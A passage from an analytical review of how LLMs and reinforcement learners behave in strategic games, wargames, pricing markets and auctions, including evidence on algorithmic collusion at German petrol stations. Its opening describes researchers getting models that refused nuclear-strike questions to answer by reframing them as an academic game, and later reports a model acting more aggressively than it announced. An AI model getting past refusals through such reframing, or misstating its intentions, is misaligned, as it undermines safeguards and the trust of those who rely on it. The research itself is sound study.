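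A model can also refuse to answer, even when refusal isn't a listed option. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refuse when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. The researchers therefore presented the decision as a move in an academic game about a fictional resource called oranium, and all nine models took part. The models could choose any level of pressure from 0, a pass, to 10, a nuclear launch. Only one country had nuclear weapons, and launching them always won the game.

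Passing in this game means giving up the winning move, so a pass is a clear sign of restraint. But the academic framing eliminates outright refusals, so the results only show what models do once they have agreed to play. They would understate how often the same models decline to take part in a decision presented as real.

### A game that ends when someone takes the money

In the crisis game, a player could end the conflict early by surrendering and losing, whereas stopping early in the Centipede Game is the selfish choice. Two players take turns choosing to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker 75% of a shared pot and the other player 25%. Passing gives the other player the next choice and makes the pot grow. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used a pot that starts at 40 and grows by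 40 per turn, with at most six turns.

If the first player takes at once, she gets 30 and the other player gets 10. If she passes and the other player takes, she gets only 20. But if both pass and she takes on the third turn, she gets 90. Passing is therefore worthwhile if she believes the other player will pass with probability above 1/7.

Equilibrium theory predicts that the first player will take on turn 1, ending the game with payoffs of 30 and 10. If the last player passes, both players get nothing in one version of the game and split the pot equally in the other. In both versions, the last player does better by taking 180. The player before should therefore take first, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to turn 1.

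The researchers asked eight models what they would do at each of the six turns and measured the probability each model gave to "take". The text describes the ordinary behaviour of seven of the models in some detail.

| Model | Behaviour without special instructions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-31B | Take almost every time at most turns |
| GPT-5.4 | Takes every time from turn 3 |
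| GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama-3.3-70B | Less likely to take at turn 4, and at turn 6 if passing leads to an equal split |
| GPT-5.1 | Always passes if the game ends in an equal split; otherwise starts taking in the second half |

The first three models chose as textbook rational players would, but two of them, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, answered correctly less than 23% of the time on the comprehension test from an earlier experiment with people. Gemma did not have this problem. A model can apparently make the equilibrium choice without understanding the game, so the choice alone is poor evidence that the model has worked out why stopping is best.

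GPT-5.1 mostly passes and GPT-5.4 mostly takes, though OpenAI released them less than six months apart. Saponara and colleagues speculate that OpenAI had made the newer model less inclined to please its users. Whatever the reason, results from one version may not hold for the next. Payne tested GPT-5.2, which came out between these two.

The models also played differently from the roughly 160 people who had played each version, and their choices were more predictable. People cooperated more when the game could end in an equal split, but most of the models hardly responded to how it would end. The researchers then told the models how much weight to give the other player's payoff, using values measured in the participants. This brought the models' choices closer to the human ones, by 25% on average when the game could end with nothing and by 36% when it could end in an equal split.

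In the version that could end with nothing, a coin toss at every turn matched people better than all but two of the adjusted models. The comparison also looks at how often a whole group takes at each turn, so it doesn't test whether a model given one person's values would predict what that person did.

The models in this study answered six separate questions and never found out how another player had responded, so no game took place and they had nothing to learn from.

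### Do the models adapt during a game?

The models had more information in the crisis games, where each turn they saw what the opponent had announced and done over the last five turns. The worst surprises stayed in the record for longer. GPT-5.2 still kept expecting opponents to be milder than they were. According to Payne, its restraint while losing never improved its position in the games without a deadline, yet it kept showing restraint. A Q-learner rewarded for territory would have lowered its estimate of restraint's value after every such turn.

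Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but 70% of its actions with values from 200 to 500 were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents failed to adjust to this pattern, although it was visible in the record. In one deadline game, Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on GPT-5.2's long history of mild actions, just before GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear one.

The models revised some of their opinions of their opponents. GPT-5.2's opponents rated its resolve as highly credible 43% of the time in games without a deadline and 67% of the time in games with one. The models seem to have been better at describing an opponent than at using that description to decide what to do.

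GPT-5.2 may have persisted because avoiding a nuclear spiral, a goal often stated in its outputs, mattered more to its choices than territory. If so, losing territory gave it no reason to change. The prompts did not say how to weigh the two goals, so the records can't show whether this or a failure to learn explains its persistence.

A model may sometimes hardly be responding to the game. League and Dawson ran Napoleonic wargames in which France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before, presumably because the model was following the historical record.

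### The effect of small changes in wording

If a model's choices come from its training and the prompt, changing the prompt without changing its meaning should have little effect. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, using ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were the same as in the stamp swap, but the players had no option to call it off. The prompt described a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, in the form of a paragraph, a list or a table.

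Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, with 30 runs for each version. The same change shifted another leading model's rate by only 1 point. Researchers therefore can't tell whether a model is sensitive to layout without testing it.

Ye and colleagues argue that the amount of testing a simulation needs should depend on the claim it is used to support. A simulation that only suggests an idea for further study needs a few checks. If it is meant to explain why something happens, its results should hold when researchers change the agents' descriptions, their memory and the rules of interaction. A simulation meant to guide policy needs the most testing.

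By this standard, Payne's games are good evidence that three models could go through 21 crises without conceding anything. His explanation of GPT-5.2's restraint is a claim about causes, and it rests on a model whose cooperation changed greatly with the layout in tests by Ye's group. Payne calls for larger tournaments and leaves the effects of different prompts to later work. A useful start would be to repeat GPT-5.2's games with the leader profiles written as a paragraph, a list and a table, and to run the same scenario with and without a deadline.

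## From simulated markets to deployed pricing and bidding algorithms

Companies already use software to set prices and place bids, so economists can compare these markets with simulated ones in which learning agents do the same job. This makes markets a better test than nuclear crises of whether simulated results carry over to the real world, since nobody can check a simulated nuclear crisis against a real one.

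The simulated agents usually learn restraint, with sellers keeping prices high and bidders keeping bids low. This differs from abstaining because the agents still take part in the market. A café that raises the price of a coffee from 3 to 4 sells fewer cups, but it stays open, and its income still depends on what the café next door charges.

In prisoner's dilemma terms, a seller cooperates with its rival by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the rival. Customers pay more when sellers cooperate. Economists call this cooperation tacit collusion when sellers achieve it without an agreement.

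### Two sellers that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learners sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period, both agents simultaneously chose one of 15 prices. These ranged from just below the competitive price (about 1.47), the Nash equilibrium of a single round, to just above the monopoly price (about 1.92), which maximises the sellers' joint profit. Simulated customers bought one of the products or neither.

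Each agent remembered both prices from the previous period, which gives 225 states and a Q-table with 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The agents began by choosing entirely at random and explored less over time. The researchers treated a run as settled when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. In the middle of the range of settings they tried, runs took 850,000 periods on average to settle, and by then the agents chose at random only about once in 5,000 periods.

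To measure the result, the researchers calculated the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where π̄ is a firm's average profit after learning, π^N its profit at competitive prices and π^M its profit at monopoly prices. A gain of 0% means full competition and 100% means perfect collusion. Across all settings, the average was between 70% and 90%.

When both agents settled on the same price, a common choice was 1.78. Under the paper's demand formula, each firm then sells to 41% of customers, compared with 47% at the competitive price, and the share of customers who buy nothing rises from 6% to 17%. So both firms stay in business and lose only a few sales each.

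The researchers then forced one agent to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other agent responded by lowering its price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. More than 95% of these price cuts were unprofitable, and on average they lowered the discounted profits of the agent that made them by 3% to 4%.

This resembles the temporary punishment that can sustain cooperation in the repeated optional prisoner's dilemma. Grim trigger never appeared, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to exploration.

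The profit gain depended on the market and on how heavily the agents weighted future profits. The first row shows the setting used for most of these tests.

| Simulated market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, demand varies unpredictably | 70% to 80% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two firms, discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

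The last figure is close to the competitive level, because rounding the competitive price up to the next price on the list gives a gain of about 12%. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) reports that agents that can see changes in demand still earned more than competitive profits. They earned more than agents facing constant demand when they gave the future little weight, and less when they gave it a lot.

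### Bidders that settle on low bids

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learners bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. Bids ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and the highest bidder won. The winner paid its own bid in a first-price auction and the loser's bid in a second-price auction. In the equilibrium of a single auction, both agents would bid 0.95 under either rule.

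In each of 1,000 experiments, the researchers ran each kind of auction a million times. In second-price auctions, the agents learned to bid as equilibrium theory predicts. In first-price auctions, their average bid was only 0.24. If both agents bid 0.25 and the seller breaks ties at random, each earns 0.375 per auction on average, fifteen times what each earns when both bid 0.95.

These agents did not remember earlier auctions, so they could not deliberately punish a rival for bidding more. Banchio and Skrzypacz instead attribute the low bids mainly to what happens after one agent tries a higher bid. If both have been bidding 0.20, an agent that bids more starts to win every time. Because it pays its own bid, it learns to outbid its rival by as little as possible. Meanwhile, the loser tries other bids, and the winner's incentive to pay less helps the two meet again at a low bid. In a second-price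 auction, the winner's bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no incentive to bid less.

The competitive outcome is a strict equilibrium in both formats, so theory suggests that some kinds of learners that start nearby should converge to it. The first-price bidders still did not reach it.

When the researchers told the agents the lowest bid that would have won, the agents could work out what every other bid would have earned, and they learned to bid competitively in first-price auctions too. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions to a first-price format.

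The low bids may also depend on the learning algorithm. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) links the low revenue to specific versions of Q-learning in which both bidders learn in the same way, and *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) notes that the original comparison of the two formats used only Q-learning. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) uses language models as sellers and bidders in similar games, but their behavior can also depend on the layout of the prompt.

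### Strategy or incomplete learning?

Agents may keep prices high because they have learned to reward high prices and punish low ones, or because they have failed to discover that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues use the word "collusion" only for the first case. They cite an earlier simulation by Waltman and Kaymak in which firms chose how much to produce. Firms without memory or concern for the future restricted output even more than other firms did, although they had no way to enforce restraint. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those firms had learned badly.

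The evidence that agents in the simulation behaved strategically is fairly strong. They punished price cuts, and prices fell almost to the competitive level when agents had no memory or put little weight on future profits. In the setting used for most tests, each agent played a best reply to the other in about half of the runs. In the other runs, they usually missed only a tiny part of the profit available to them.

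The memoryless Q-learners in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* keep returning to cooperation because of an error in their estimates. With the stamp-swap payoffs, both agents value cooperating at about 3 per round after a period of mutual cooperation. One of them tries defecting, gets 5 and keeps doing it. The other soon defects as well, and the estimates for defecting fall towards 1. But the estimates for cooperating hardly change, because the agents now rarely cooperate. Cooperating therefore looks better again, and if both return to it at about the same time, the cycle starts over.

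These outdated estimates bring sellers back to high prices, whereas the baker's kept her away from a good market. The paper proves that the cycles disappear if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

Exploration should help correct such errors, but how much is less clear. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* cites a proof that certain learners always end up colluding if their choices involve no randomness, while continued random exploration prevents this. Yet Banchio and Skrzypacz found that even when exploration never faded, their agents moved through irregular cycles instead of settling on one pair of bids, and the average bid remained far below the equilibrium, so the market was still not competitive.

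In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) studies learners that choose from a continuous range of actions and shows that their long-run behaviour corresponds to equilibria that are stable points of a differential equation. In his main example, firms decide how much to produce. If they observe only the last price, the payoffs of a single round determine whether they can learn the competitive outcome. If they observe a particular, richer record of past play, they never learn it, and may instead learn to produce little and punish deviations by producing a lot.

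This dispute matters for whether collusion in simulations carries over to deployed algorithms. A company loses money if its software overlooks a profitable price cut, so it has a reason to repair or replace the software. It has no such reason if rivals would punish the price cut and lower its profits. Collusion sustained by punishment is therefore more likely to survive once companies improve their software than collusion that depends on overlooking profitable price cuts.

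### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report every price change in real time, so the researchers had detailed price data, but they did not know which stations used the software.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, describe in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* how the team inferred this. For each station, they looked for abrupt changes in the number of price changes per day, the speed of its response to rivals, its response to oil prices, and its response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

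Stations that buy new software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. The study therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a particular station would adopt it. By this estimate, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by about 15%. The estimate is reliable only if those brands did not make other changes at the same time that raised margins.

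The effect differed by market. The first two rows below come from a draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), and the last comes from Clark and Ershov's summary of the final results.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No statistically significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two or three stations, all adopt | Increase of almost 40% |

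If the software only helped stations predict demand, stations without competitors should have benefited too, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. The 2021 draft also found that margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software, as one would expect if the algorithms needed time to learn. After adoption, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but not more likely to follow a price increase. Because quick responses were one of the signs used to identify adopters, this difference is more informative than the quick responses themselves.

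The estimates varied more across versions of the study than the overall pattern did. In the 2020 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues estimated that margins rose by 12% overall and by nearly 30% in two-station markets where both stations adopted pricing algorithms. In the 2021 draft, the estimates were 9% and 38%. The share of stations classified as adopters was about 30% in both drafts and 20% in the final version.

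Even the final version does not establish what the software was doing. The researchers could not observe which program a station used or whether its rivals used the same one. If rivals shared a program, its provider might have coordinated their prices by pooling their data. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of pricing software to find out. They also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

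Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025) object in *Beyond Human Intervention* that field studies cannot separate collusive strategies from better pricing models introduced at the same time. The lack of an effect at stations without competitors weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, because a better model of rivals' prices would also help only where there are rivals.

Speed alone is another possible explanation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* shows that fast, automated pricing can raise prices without the usual collusive strategies. In its model, all firms may charge more even if only one has the faster technology. That prediction does not fit the German data well, since they show no increase when only one of two stations adopted. But the model also predicts high prices when every firm has fast software.

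### Rents and online shops

Evidence from other markets is mixed. Knowledge at Wharton describes a working paper by Ron Berman and Hangcheng Zhao that repeated nearly 2,400 product searches on Amazon over time and found lower prices in categories where algorithmic pricing was widespread and shoppers considered few options. Sellers on Amazon also compete for visibility. If their software learns to bid less for advertising, their costs fall, which could partly explain the lower prices.

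In the United States, much of the legal debate concerns RealPage, a company whose software helps landlords set rents. Clark and Ershov counted more than 20 lawsuits against it in 2022 and 2023. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) quotes a RealPage executive on the software's role in a 14.5% rent increase in Nashville: "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." This admission doesn't measure how much of the increase the software caused.

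The RealPage dispute does not show that the software learned to collude. The Cato Institute (2026) summarises policymakers' concern that competing firms may hire the same provider, receive similar recommendations and share private data through it. A shared provider could recommend high prices from its first day, so the dispute provides little evidence about how separate learning agents interact.

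### Learning to stay out of a market

The closest case to learned withdrawal in this research is a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, where advertisers bid to appear next to search results for different keywords. Each agent learns to bid only on the keywords most valuable to it and abstains from the other auctions, leaving them to its rivals. Abstaining was a protection against defectors in the stamp swap, but here it is a way of cooperating, because each agent gives up some keywords and pays less for those it keeps.

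Abstaining would have no advantage when only one item is for sale, as in Banchio and Skrzypacz's auctions. An agent that bids 0.05 against a rival's 0.25 loses and pays nothing, just as if it had not bid, but it would win if the rival were absent. Even a small entry fee could give abstaining an advantage, much as the postage charge did in the stamp swap.

Calvano and colleagues included a firm that leaves the market, but it left and returned at random. An option to leave for a payoff of 0 would not have helped the agents, since every price they could choose was above cost. Even at the highest price, about 1.97, a firm would sell to a quarter of customers if its rival charged 1.78.

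Fixed costs could make leaving worthwhile. The paper leaves out costs such as rent because they don't affect pricing while both firms stay in business. But a firm that closes may save its rent, and this saving is its outside payoff. By the paper's demand formula, each firm earns 0.22 per period before rent at the competitive price and 0.32 if both charge 1.78. If closing saved 0.25 per period, both firms would want to stay if they could keep prices high, but not if they competed.

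If one firm left, the other could charge about 1.80 and earn 0.55. One firm's exit makes staying more attractive to the other, so competition would drive out one firm rather than both. In the hunting game and the stamp swap, by contrast, one player's absence left the other with nothing to gain by playing.

None of the field studies above documents a deployed system that learned to stay out of a market. Such a case would also be hard to recognise, because an outsider would see the same inactivity if the program had stopped for another reason. An advertiser's program may stop bidding on a keyword because earlier bids lost money, or because it has reached its owner's spending limit. A trading program may stop because it has learned that its trades lose money, or because a fixed rule halts it after a certain loss. To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need the program's settings and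 a record of how its estimates changed.

### When a simulated result carries over

A simulated agent should have the same actions available as the deployed program it is compared with. Calvano's agents and petrol-pricing software largely meet this condition, since both choose prices. But neither decides whether to sell at all, so even if they behaved identically, that would not show that either would learn to withdraw. The available forms of withdrawal should also match, because skipping one auction is a different choice from closing an account.

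The simulated payoff for staying out must also match the real one. Banchio and Skrzypacz give a losing bidder a payoff of 0, but a real advertiser that skips an auction can spend the money in other auctions, where returns may change from day to day. In the pricing example, both firms would stay in the market even at competitive prices if closing saved 0.20, but not if it saved 0.25.

Learning time varies greatly between markets. An advertiser that takes part in 5,000 auctions a day reaches a million in 200 days, so the length of the auction simulations is realistic. A petrol station that changes its price ten times a day would need 233 years to go through 850,000 periods. Calvano's agents started to raise their profits long before they had settled, but if the German stations' software learned to collude within a year, it must still have learned much faster than these Q-learners. Assad and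 colleagues' 2020 draft describes one program, Pricecast Fuel, that first trains on historical data, so it would have done some of its learning before it began setting prices.

Calvano and colleagues tested how useful such a head start would be. They took agents that had finished learning, paired them with new opponents and turned off exploration. The average profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but to a somewhat lower level than before. With exploration turned back on, the agents could reach the original level.

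Exploration after deployment would matter even more for a program that had withdrawn from the market. The rematched agents could adapt without exploring because they still received the results of the prices they charged, whereas a bidder that stays out receives none. Google's information about the lowest winning bid doesn't fill this gap, because it goes to buyers who took part in the auction. If the simulated agent keeps exploring permanently and the deployed one doesn't explore, the simulated agent may return to a market that the deployed one never tries again.

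The drop to 20% also shows that results depend heavily on the opponent, even when the new opponent uses the same learning method. Grondin and colleagues found that agents with different learning settings had difficulty achieving high profits for all firms. More complex agents that also model their rivals' behaviour could restore those profits. The German result for markets with a single adopter is consistent with this, since the other station presumably still relied on people or simpler rules.

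Finally, people may override what a program has learned. According to the 2020 draft, users of Pricecast Fuel can set a minimum price or tell it to maintain market share instead of maximising profit. A minimum price can stop the software from undercutting a rival, and in price data this would look like learned restraint. Clark and Ershov report software developers' claim that most customers let their programs run without human intervention, but the price data cannot confirm this. They and Calvano's group both suggest that authorities test suspicious algorithms in simulated markets. The results would apply to the real market only if the authorities tested the program with the owner's limits switched on.
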